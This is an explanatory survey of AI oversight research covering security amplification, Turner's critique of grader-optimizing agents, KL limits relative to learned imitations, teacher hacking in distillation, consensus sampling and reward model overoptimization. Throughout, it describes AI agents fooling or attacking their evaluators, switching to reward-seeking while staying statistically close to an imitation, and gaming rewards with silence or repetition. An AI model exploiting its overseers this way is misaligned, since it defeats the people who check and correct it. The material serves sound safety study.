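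Evan Hubinger has argued for a version of amplification that avoids training on approval. Each new model imitates the person and their helpers, so the ideal result is equivalent to a huge organization of people consulting one another. If each model is instead trained to maximize approval, the organization also contains models optimizing for the approval of the members below them. One commenter agreed that imitation seemed safer, but suspected that the organization would fail to solve many problems unless its members searched for the answer that earned the most approval, which would bring back the exploits.

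A model can attack its overseer without meaning to, so an overseer who can read the model's reasoning might still not catch the attack before it happens. Training might reward a line of thought about an unrelated topic because it happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer, and a check for hostile intentions would find none. In a discussion of this case, one researcher suggested inspecting the versions of the model produced during training, finding the last one the overseer can still judge, and retraining from there. This works only if training changes the model gradually, and the researcher acknowledged that it still requires an overseer who isn't too easy to fool.

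### Security amplification

Christiano hoped to make the evaluator more secure through *security amplification*, which combines many copies of an overseer into a group that is harder to fool than any one copy. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes the overseer stop cooperating honestly with the person they are talking to. An attack might be a threat, a clever argument, or a strange input that looks harmless. A vote among ten copies doesn't help, because an argument that corrupts one will corrupt all ten. Imitation doesn't help either, because a good imitator of a person will fall for whatever the person falls for.

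His proposed method, *meta-execution*, never shows any copy the whole input. Suppose the overseer fails whenever they read the phrase "not playing solitaire". When a message contains that phrase, the group receives the message as a list of words, each held by a separate copy who sees only that word and answers questions about it. Other copies ask these questions and work out what the sentence means without reading the words together. The copies don't know which phrase is dangerous, but they can vary their own wording at random to make it hard for an attacker to get them to say it.

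*Universality and security amplification*, a later essay by Christiano, tries to make this precise. Suppose he picks questions at random, by any method that isn't malicious. Half the time, he picks a random question and then takes one of the smaller questions that arise in answering it. The complexity of a question Q is −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that he picks Q, so questions that come up often are simple.

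Splitting a question reduces its complexity if the smaller question could have come from many larger ones. For example, someone might ask for the date of an event to find out whether it caused the Great Depression, or to find out whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Let S be the total probability of all the larger questions that could lead to a particular smaller one, and suppose each larger question splits into N parts. The smaller question then has a probability of at least S/(2N), which is S/32 when N is 16. It is therefore simpler than the larger question it came from if that question has a probability below S/32, which means the smaller question has to leave out about five bits of information about the larger one.

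If the group can split every question until each piece is simpler than the simplest attack on one overseer, no copy of the overseer sees an attack. Building a group out of such groups should make the simplest attack more complex again.

The simplest questions still have to be safe, and people could test that. Christiano estimates that one person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people would produce two million. He thinks that by concentrating on suspicious questions, they could find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance. That makes it realistic to check whether 100 million (10^8) random questions contain an attack. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random questions would contain no attacks and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10^30, and he didn't know where in between attacks would begin to appear.

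Christiano's measure of complexity is closely related to the quantilizer's bound. He defines the complexity of a non-random source of questions as the logarithm of the largest factor by which it makes any question likelier than under μ. A quantilizer limits the same kind of factor to 1/q. If one in 10^20 random questions is an attack, a source that makes no question more than 10^8 times likelier produces an attack at most once in 10^12 questions. Security amplification relies on making attacks rarer, whereas the quantilizer keeps the factor small. Christiano was sure that his definition of complexity would need replacing.

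### The low-bandwidth overseer

William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), calls an overseer who sees only small pieces of the input *low-bandwidth*. A *high-bandwidth* overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as they can. Seeing more of the input makes the overseer more capable but easier to attack, and one corrupted copy can pass the attack on to the others.

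Saunders estimated how much a low-bandwidth overseer could see at once if the number of possible inputs were at either end of Christiano's range.

| Kind of input | 10^8 possible inputs | 10^30 possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of gray | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

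Because the number of inputs is finite, someone could record the person's response to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a large group of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

People have many skills that they can't break into steps. A translator who never sees a whole sentence translates it badly, and after enough rounds of amplification the group might only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss if the group can learn to use outside help, such as human translators, safely. He also thinks explicit reasoning could replace some lost skills. He tried a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows, making simpler and simpler claims until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, he believed an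 honest debater could win quite easily. Saunders was less confident. He thought that instead of learning to reason from people, a low-bandwidth system learns explicit reasoning that people must first work out.

Even if security amplification worked, it would remove only the weaknesses that come from the person, and a learned model of that person can add new ones. The exploit in the three-action example might be an action that the person would really overrate, or one that only the model overrates. Splitting up the questions can help only with the first kind of error.

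A group can also go wrong even when every member is safe. In Christiano's example, a group asks what the user wants, then asks which behavior is best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but together they produce a search for the best action according to an approximate model of the user, which is what an approval maximizer does. No member has received an attack, so restricting what members see doesn't prevent this. Christiano thought the human overseer would have to understand which kinds of optimization are dangerous and avoid setting them up. Some arguments might also remain convincing however finely the group divides them, and he was unsure whether to count those as attacks.

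He later added a note to his original proposal saying that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. A commenter who later searched LessWrong found one passing mention of security amplification or meta-execution in three years.

More recent research on building strong evaluators in stages gives some reason for caution. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which can then help to oversee a stronger one still. In the paper's numerical examples, this succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points above the first overseer, and less often as the gap grows. Elo is the rating scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91%. The paper doesn't study meta-execution, but an evaluator that loses about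 half of its contests cannot withstand search.

### Turner's case against aiming at a score

Turner's argument concerns a design in which an *actor* proposes plans, a *grader* scores them, and a high score is the main or only thing the actor wants. He set it out in a series of essays in 2022. It has four premises:

1. If an agent wants only a high score, a plan that fools the grader serves it as well as a plan that deserves the score.
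2. When plans can be long and varied, some of them will fool any grader that people know how to build.
3. A sufficiently capable agent will find such plans, because they have the highest scores.
4. An agent can plan intelligently without wanting a high score from any grader.

Turner concludes that developers should stop trying to make graders robust and should instead build agents that don't optimize for a grader's approval. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural."

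To support the second premise, he imagines a panel of people who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. He expects some of the vast number of possible plans to contain a sequence that impairs everyone on the panel and makes them report an enormous number. The panel can be hypothetical, so the problem isn't one of tampering with a real judge. He thinks the same problem would arise if the goal were to pet dogs or play tic-tac-toe, which suggests to him that the design is at fault, not the complexity of human values.

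Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against the agent it grades, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the agent. Improving both together doesn't reassure him. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising one, but not when the planner knows how the judge thinks and wants to fool them.

He makes a partial exception for approval-directed agents, because they choose single actions and there are far fewer actions than plans. He expects little trouble if the set of possible actions is small, but if an action can be a three-paragraph description in English, he expects a smart agent to find exploits. He also doubts that quantilizing would help, because he sees no reason to think a safe cutoff exists when the agent draws plans uniformly from all possible plans. That objection doesn't apply to a quantilizer that starts from human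 behavior.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Turner illustrates with a mother whose child is misbehaving at school. She could make the child care about whatever she would *evaluate* as hard work, or make the child care about working hard. At first both children behave well. Then the first child notices that the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that she unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve him. A far more intelligent version of this child might discover that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard makes its model of the mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The second child has no reason to draw the scribbles, because they don't involve hard work.

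The second child's values don't have to be perfect. Turner thinks of a value as a large collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations, so someone who likes candy would still like it if a few of these influences disappeared. Values also affect what the child thinks about next, so a child who wants to work hard has a reason to avoid lines of thought that would corrupt that wish. The child can predict that considering a plan would be a mistake, even if the plan would look wonderful once considered. Christiano's internal approval-direction is similarly meant to produce an agent that never looks for actions its overseer misjudges.

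Turner accepts grading an agent during training. For a diamond-making agent, he suggests taking a pretrained model and rewarding it when it collects diamonds. He expects this to shape what the agent cares about without making it care about the rewards themselves.

Turner also rejects Christiano's point about competition. A commenter had objected that an agent that searches for the maximum would beat one that doesn't. Turner replied that the maximizing agent wastes effort because it has to protect its own judgment against the plans it is searching for.

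### Can a plan generator come to target its own evaluator?

Turner sketched a planning program to illustrate the alternative. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, predicts how many diamonds each would lead to, and keeps the first one that improves the prediction. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement.

Alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought this looked just like the design Turner was criticizing. The part of the program that proposes changes seems to have no purpose except to raise the diamond predictor's output. Shah asked why this wasn't a search for high scores from a grader inside the agent. An agent that instead predicted an external grader's score would still choose plans by the output of a predictive model, and Shah thought the danger would depend on how well that model detected tricks.

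Turner answered that the proposals would differ. An agent that earned its rewards by making diamonds learns to suggest things like better ways of synthesizing them, while one that earned its rewards by getting high scores learns to suggest studying the grader. The first agent may stumble on a plan that fools its own predictor, but it hasn't learned to look for one. He compared the program to the standard method of training neural networks, which reduces a model's error a little at each step but doesn't reliably find the model with the least error. He acknowledged that he couldn't precisely define the kind of agent he was warning against.

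Shah responded that Turner had moved the question to the agent's training. If safety depends on which rewards shaped the agent, someone has to explain why training would produce the right values. Training might instead produce a child who loves difficult challenges, signs up for increasingly hard courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Shah thought both designs fail if they are imperfect enough. An agent that wants a high score manipulates the grader, and an agent with slightly wrong values competes with people for resources.

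The objection is serious because training needs an evaluator too. The apple-collecting agents learned to move the blocks that stored their feedback because doing so had raised their reward, whether or not they "wanted" a high score in Turner's sense. If training sometimes rewards plans that fool the evaluator, the agent will learn to generate more of them. Turner's proposal therefore needs rewards that are accurate in the situations the agent meets during training. That is much easier than judging every possible plan correctly, but it isn't trivial.

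One of Turner's examples shows that a mind can optimize against its own approval. A person's desire for luxury might lead them to consider buying a gold laptop and to emphasize that the purchase would stimulate the economy and so help others. This framing is designed to win over the person's altruism. Turner identifies this as motivated reasoning and speculates that a smart enough agent would outgrow it.

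### What each view predicts when search stays the same

One way to compare the two views is to keep the amount of search fixed and change something else.

| Change | Christiano's view predicts | Turner's view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator becomes harder to fool, but the agent still aims for its score | Exploits become rarer, until the search can't find any | Some exploits disappear, but a capable agent finds others |
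| The evaluator stays the same, but the agent stops aiming for its score | Exploits remain wherever the agent still searches hard | Exploits become rare, because the agent no longer looks for them |

Developers can test the first row directly. Ye and colleagues compared a frozen discriminator with one that kept learning, and only the frozen one failed. Developers can also test an evaluator that gives unfamiliar actions lower scores. The second row is harder to test because developers choose an agent's rewards but can't directly choose the goals it learns.

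The result also depends on what "the same search" means. Suppose two agents each consider 100 plans and use the same flawed evaluator. If one in a million of the first agent's proposals is an exploit, it picks an exploit about 0.01% of the time. If one in ten of the second agent's proposals is an exploit, it picks one almost every time. The agents search equally hard if search is measured by the number of plans considered, and the difference comes entirely from what they propose, as Turner would expect. But people choose the exploit only once in a thousand decisions, so exploits are 100 times as common in the second agent's proposals as in human decisions. Measured against human behavior, the second agent was already optimizing much harder before it compared any plans.

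A developer could instead cap how many times likelier the agent is than a person to take any given action. With a small cap, changing the evaluator or the agent's aim can't make much difference. With a cap of 1,000, the agent could take the exploit every time, and whether it does depends on both.

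## Does closeness to a learned imitation keep an agent as safe as the human?

To limit how much more likely an agent is than a person to take an action, developers would need to know the person's probability of taking it, which nobody knows. They instead train a model, the *learned base policy*, on examples of human behavior and keep the agent close to that model. Any guarantee is then relative to the model, which may differ from the person.

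Suppose the person in the three-action example takes the ordinary action 90% of the time, the good action 10% of the time, and never the exploit. The learned base policy gives these actions nearly correct probabilities of 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001. Sampling from it is almost as safe as asking the person, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes the exploit 1% of the time. The quantilizer's bound still holds, but it multiplies the learned base policy's average hidden cost, which is 0.11, rather than the person's, which is zero. With the person's true probabilities, the same quantilizer would always take the good action and get 8 instead of an average of 6.92.

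Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study this gap in agents trained by reinforcement learning with a limit on their KL divergence from a learned base policy. Developers commonly train chat models with this kind of penalty. The paper concludes that such a limit does not reliably control an advanced agent, even if the people the base policy imitates are perfectly safe.

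### Three divergences

Supervised training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person did. Minimizing the average penalty minimizes the KL divergence of the person relative to the model. Actions the person never takes are absent from the training data, so giving one a small probability barely raises the penalty. In the example, moving one thousandth of the probability from the good action to the exploit raises the penalty by 0.001 nats.

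For the quantilizer with q = 0.1, the relevant divergences are:

| Divergence | Size in the example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Person relative to the learned base policy | 0.001 nats | Imitation training makes it small |
| Agent relative to the learned base policy | 2.3 nats | The developer sets a limit |
| Agent relative to the person | Infinite | Nobody |

Safety depends on the last row. The first two rows don't limit it as they would with ordinary distances, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Under that rule, if two towns are each within ten miles of a third town, they are within twenty miles of each other. Cohen and colleagues use a coin flip to prove that KL divergence breaks the rule.

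Developers can make both the agent's and the person's divergence from the learned base policy as small as they like without limiting the agent's divergence from the person, which is the one that matters. For example, suppose the person is a coin that never lands heads, while the base policy and the agent are identical coins that land heads with probability ε/2, where ε is any positive number up to 1. The agent's divergence from the base policy is zero, and the person's is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes lands heads and the person never does.

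With ε = 0.01, the agent's coin lands heads only once in 200 flips on average, even though the divergence is infinite. The proof removes the guarantee but doesn't show that the agent will do harm often. How often it does harm depends on how much probability the model assigns to actions the person never takes, and on how strongly the agent selects for them.

### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

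A model can reasonably give such actions some probability. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n trials. After 998 decisions without an exploit, the rule gives a probability of 0.001 that the next decision will be one. The record doesn't justify a probability of zero, because a person who takes the exploit once in a thousand decisions could easily have produced it.

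More examples reduce this probability in familiar situations, but the model has no relevant examples for a situation unlike any in the data. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves a related result for question-answering models. For some distributions of questions, the model's worst-case divergence from the demonstrator is infinite no matter how many demonstrations it gets, because on an unseen question it may give some probability to an answer the demonstrator would never give.

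Cohen and colleagues add that a careful learner should be especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior. A learner that prefers simple explanations will give "from now on, they say nothing" more weight than a complicated pattern of speech. It may also be reluctant to rule out the behavior that gets the most reward, because "do whatever gets the most reward" is a short description, even if carrying it out takes great skill.

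### Why switching costs a fixed amount

The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized imitator based on *Solomonoff induction*. The imitator considers every computer program that could be producing the person's actions, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. It then updates the weights as it observes the person's actions, and predicts by taking the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

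Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the agent's first chance to send an email to the White House. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person's actions. Write a second version that makes the same predictions until E happens, and after that predicts the actions of an agent searching for high reward.
2. The second version is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the event, the reward, a number that sets the search's target, and a fixed amount of code for the search itself. The second version's initial weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the first's.
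3. Until E happens, the two versions make identical predictions. No amount of data on the person's behavior can favor one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. This is true of every program the learner considers. When E happens, reward-seeking behavior therefore has at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. An agent that switches to this behavior makes any course of action at most 2^Δ times likelier than the learned base policy does. Its KL divergence is at most Δ × ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

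How far an agent must diverge from the learned imitation to seek reward does not depend on how long it keeps seeking reward, or on how the people in the data behaved. The agent can imitate people faithfully, with almost no divergence, until something new happens, and then use all the divergence it is allowed.

How worrying this is depends on Δ. Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part as small, since it covers a search procedure, a rule for updating beliefs and a few conditional statements. But even a program of 125 characters at 8 bits each is 1,000 bits long, or 693 nats. That is far over a total limit of 10 or 20 nats, but it is within the limit for an agent that writes a million words and is allowed an average of 0.001 nats per word, which adds up to 1,000 nats. The theorem is therefore a much stronger argument against limits set per word or per step than against a tight limit on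 the agent's total.

It also leaves mild selection among whole plans fairly safe. If Δ is 100 bits and the learned base policy gives reward-seeking only the guaranteed minimum probability, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises that probability from 2^−100 to 100 × 2^−100, which is still negligible. But the theorem guarantees only a lower bound on that probability, and a real model might make dangerous behavior far more likely.

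The theorem proves that a policy with nearly maximal reward fits within the allowance, but not that training would find that policy or that it would be harmful. The paper bases its claim of harm on earlier work arguing that an agent can secure the highest possible reward only by taking control of whatever might interrupt it. If harmless behavior earned the highest reward, an agent could make the same switch without hurting anyone.

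Measuring closeness differently does not help much. *Total variation distance* measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with a limit on this distance raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its reward, even if the base policy is the person's actual policy. In the three-action example, an agent allowed to move 5% of its probability would move that entire 5% to the exploit. With a KL limit and the person's true probabilities as the base policy, the agent could not take the exploit.

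### Why more data helps so slowly

With more data, more events have already happened, so the simplest event that hasn't happened yet takes more bits to describe. This raises the penalty for switching, but very slowly. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new event in the last month of your life with the simplest new event in your second month. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm and the logarithm of the logarithm.

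The proof uses a simple event, the agent reaching a certain step. Some step numbers are enormous but easy to describe, such as powers of two. After a million steps, the next power of two is 2^20, and after a trillion it is 2^40. Writing the exponent in binary takes five bits for 20 and six for 40, so a million times as much experience adds about one bit to the description, or 0.7 nats to the penalty for switching. The agent also never has to wait longer than it has already run, because the next power of two is at most twice the current step.

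A practical learner probably wouldn't expect a person to start behaving differently at step 1,048,576. Cohen and colleagues think the general point still applies to real systems, and cite self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that even enormous datasets don't contain.

### An agent that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether an agent can behave in simple, unusual ways while staying close to a real language model. They used the base version of Mixtral, a language model from Mistral, to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and the agent they were training wrote the teacher's. After each reply from the student, a second model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

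The base policy was Mixtral's prediction of what the teacher would write. The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and if they made the penalty large enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They therefore gave the agent a fixed budget of nats for the whole conversation and designed the network so that it couldn't exceed the budget. They trained three agents with 20 nats each and four with 10, then discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it hadn't learned to get much reward.

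The 20-nat agents learned to have the teacher say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a conversation of empty replies collects many moderate rewards in a limited space. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. They used much of their budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it used almost none. The theorem describes the same pattern, in which the agent draws on its budget once, to switch behavior. The 10-nat budget was too small for agents to change the spacing or make the student's replies reliably empty, but they used nearly all of it moving in that direction.

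The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts. In every comparison between teachers, it usually preferred the one that had stayed closer to the base policy.

| Comparison | Usually judged better | Usually judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
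| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation while keeping the total budget the same, which halved the average number of nats per token. The teacher was silent about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20, although a lower average might be expected to make the agent look more human. Once the agent has used the nats needed for the switch, a longer conversation gives it more time to benefit. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

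Ten nats corresponds to a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents were further from the source of the data than from Mixtral's imitation of it. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody measured it. Mixtral's training text could include blank templates or broken transcripts. In that case, the probability Mixtral gave to silence may have been an accurate imitation of an untrustworthy source.

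The experiment does not test the theorem's premise that nearly optimal behavior has a short description, which is why an agent can seek reward while staying close to the imitation. Silence is simple and probably optimal for this reward, but its optimality is not what makes it simple. A different reward might favor behavior that is hard to describe and therefore requires a larger departure from the imitation. The theory also concerns a learner that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so if it goes wrong here, developers should be wary as their own systems become more careful. Current networks might behave better or worse than the ideal. They can be more confident than the evidence justifies that a person would never do something, and when the person indeed never would, this overconfidence makes them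 safer base policies.

### When a student exploits its teacher

In the Mixtral experiment, a reward pulled the agent away from human behavior. Imitation can go wrong even without a reward, if the imitator copies an imperfect model. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies this in *distillation*, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". It defines *teacher hacking* as the student getting closer to the teacher while getting further from what the teacher was meant to represent.

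Detecting this requires knowing the truth, so the researchers used a 3-billion-parameter language model to stand in for human experts. They trained an 800-million-parameter teacher on that model's answers, and then a 250-million-parameter student on the teacher's. The student made 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's summaries of news articles. Its divergence from the teacher kept falling, but its divergence from the expert stand-in fell and then rose.

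This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Tiapkin and colleagues measured both divergences on new articles. The student kept getting better at imitating the teacher there too, and it had learned the teacher's flaws along with its strengths.

Teacher hacking was easy to avoid. It did not appear when the researchers generated fresh answers throughout training, or when they stopped after one to three passes over the data. For a given number of answers, it was worse when they came from fewer prompts. Developers can also watch for it without access to the ground truth, because the student's divergence from the teacher stopped following its usual smooth curve around the time the hacking began. These are mild results from small models, and by themselves they suggest that teacher hacking is a manageable side effect of reusing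 data.

Later experiments found a form that fresh data doesn't prevent. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives the probability of each token in it, so every training example is new. The training reduces the divergence of the student relative to the teacher, the direction that matters for safety. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that students trained this way could match the teacher almost perfectly by repeating themselves. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. On a fixed set of mathematics problems, the share of answers with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%.

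After a phrase has appeared sixteen times in a row, a language model reasonably predicts it a seventeenth time, as a person would. Sixteen repetitions reduced the student's divergence from the teacher by a factor of 63. In one example, the median divergence fell to 0.0004 nats per token, so at that rate another thousand tokens of the loop would add only 0.4 nats. When Yu and colleagues had the teacher continue the student's loops, it kept repeating the phrase in 93% of cases. The teacher's prediction is good given what the student has written, but the teacher would rarely have written that text itself.

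Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show that a model's own behavior can be a misleading guide to what it will reward. They use the teacher's probabilities as a reward for the student. In one pairing of models, 99.4% of the trained student's answers hit the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive. The training curves looked as smooth as those of a successful run, and the share of problems the student solved even rose from 0.2% to 5.4%.

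Even before training, the teacher's scores favored the student's overlong and repetitive answers. Cui and colleagues reduced the problem by excluding answers that hit the length limit from training, which raised average accuracy by 3.08 points. Starting with a student already trained on better examples also helped. Both remedies keep the student away from answers that the teacher scores wrongly, without improving the teacher's scoring.

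Neither study involves human demonstrators or tests the theorem, and repetition is a harmless and obvious failure. But both show that a model can be safe to sample from yet unsafe to optimize against. Developers usually check a base policy by reading what it writes, so they learn little about the probability it will give to strange text written by another system.

### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

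Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the learned base policy with one that never gives an action more probability than the person would. They call it *pessimistic* because, for each action, it uses the lowest probability from any credible explanation of the person's behavior. The design comes from an earlier imitator by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which returns some decisions to a human demonstrator.

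The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the person by their current weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all those ranked at least as high, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

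Suppose it has kept three hypotheses with equal weight, and the first happens to be true.

| | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A (the truth) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis B | 0.88 | 0.119 | 0.001 | – |
| Hypothesis C | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | – |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.0963 | 0.0037 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.05 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its hypotheses, so one wrong hypothesis is enough to give the exploit some probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 built on this average takes the exploit 3.7% of the time and gets an expected true value of about 4.0. If it instead gives each action at most ten times its pessimistic probability, which is the minimum across the hypotheses, it takes the good action 70% of the time and the ordinary one 30%, for an expected value of 7.1. Likewise, the strange reward-seeking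 programs in the theorem can add probability to an action when the learner averages its hypotheses, but can only reduce it when the learner takes the minimum.

The guarantee holds only if the true description of the person is among the hypotheses the imitator keeps. If α is less than δ times that description's initial weight, the imitator keeps it forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator's pessimistic probability of any action is then no higher than the person's own, so an agent's divergence from the person is no greater than its divergence from the imitator. A developer who limits the agent's divergence from the imitator to 10 nats therefore limits its divergence from the person to the same amount, which also prevents the agent from doing anything the person would never do.

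Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent avoids any action that, given what it knows, the person *might* refuse to take. In an unfamiliar situation, that can include every action. The pessimistic probabilities may then all be zero, so the agent can only ask the person what to do.

How often it would ask is uncertain. When the imitator acts alone, the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over an infinite lifetime, so asking must become rare but need not stop. For example, if the imitator asked at decision number t with probability 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, yet it would ask about 2,000 times in its first million decisions. An agent that searches for reward may reach unfamiliar situations more often than an imitator, and so need more help.

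Nobody can build the pessimistic imitator yet, because the ideal version compares every possible program, which no computer can do, and no known practical approximation keeps the guarantee. Choosing α is also difficult. It should be a few orders of magnitude below the initial weight of the true description, but the designers don't know that weight. If they set α too high, the imitator may discard the true description. If they set α very low, the imitator keeps many more descriptions, which disagree more often, so it asks for help more often.

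The obvious approximation is to train several models and take the lowest probability that any of them gives. This doesn't help if every model gives the exploit the same probability, such as 0.001. Cohen and colleagues think the approach may be a step forward, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant explanations.

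### Sampling only where several models agree

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a computable algorithm related to this idea. It is meant to prevent harms that nobody can detect by inspecting a model's output, such as a secret message hidden in an image. The algorithm combines k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, but we don't need to know which ones.

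The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then averages the s lowest probabilities that the models give this answer, divides by the average over all k models, and accepts the answer with the resulting probability. If it rejects R answers in a row, it returns no answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, however unsafe the others are. For example, if two of three models give the exploit zero probability and s is 2, the algorithm never returns the exploit.

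They tested this with three sources of images, one of which hid a fake credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned one. It declined to answer 37% of the time when allowed a single attempt and never when allowed four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model and the third used a fixed pattern that the others were very unlikely to produce.

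The guarantee is harder to apply to learned imitations of people, because it requires some of the models to be safe in the relevant situation, and the argument from simplicity suggests that well-trained imitators will tend to share the same weakness. If each has too little data to rule out some simple behavior, they will all give it some probability, and the algorithm will treat that agreement as a sign of safety.

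The safe models must also give similar probabilities to the same answers. That is plausible for a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula, but Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. The overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer, so the algorithm might almost always decline to give a long free-form answer.

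## How much of the exploitation comes from optimization strength?

The quantilizer's bound describes the worst case, and it is relative to a base policy that may be wrong. A developer can't use it to predict how soon a particular evaluator will fail as the search against it gets stronger. Measuring that requires knowing the true value of whatever the search finds, which would take a huge number of human judgments. Experimenters therefore usually use a large *reward model*, a network that scores answers, in place of the person. They train smaller reward models to predict which answers the large one scores higher, optimize against a small one, and check the results with the large one.

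### Overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design. Its "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the "proxy" models that learned from it had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the proxies were trained on 90,000 of them. The researchers optimized language models against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern they called *overoptimization*.

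If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold score well:

- for best-of-n, d × (a − b × d)
- for reinforcement learning, d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a measures how quickly optimization helps at first, and b how quickly the gains erode. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Since the divergence is d squared, best-of-n has lost all its gains at four times the peak's divergence. For reinforcement learning, the ratio is e², or about 7.4. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

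The quality of the evaluator strongly affected these curves. For best-of-n, both coefficients varied smoothly with the size of the proxy, while for reinforcement learning only b needed to change. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance at any size. The size of the language model being optimized mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

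A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle sooner, much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so they concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how hard different methods optimize. A developer who finds that an evaluator stays reliable at 6 nats of best-of-n therefore still doesn't know how many nats of reinforcement learning it will stay reliable for.

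Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the falling part of the curves, because choosing answers by noisy scores still raises the gold score on average. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must be more systematically wrong about the answers it rates highest.

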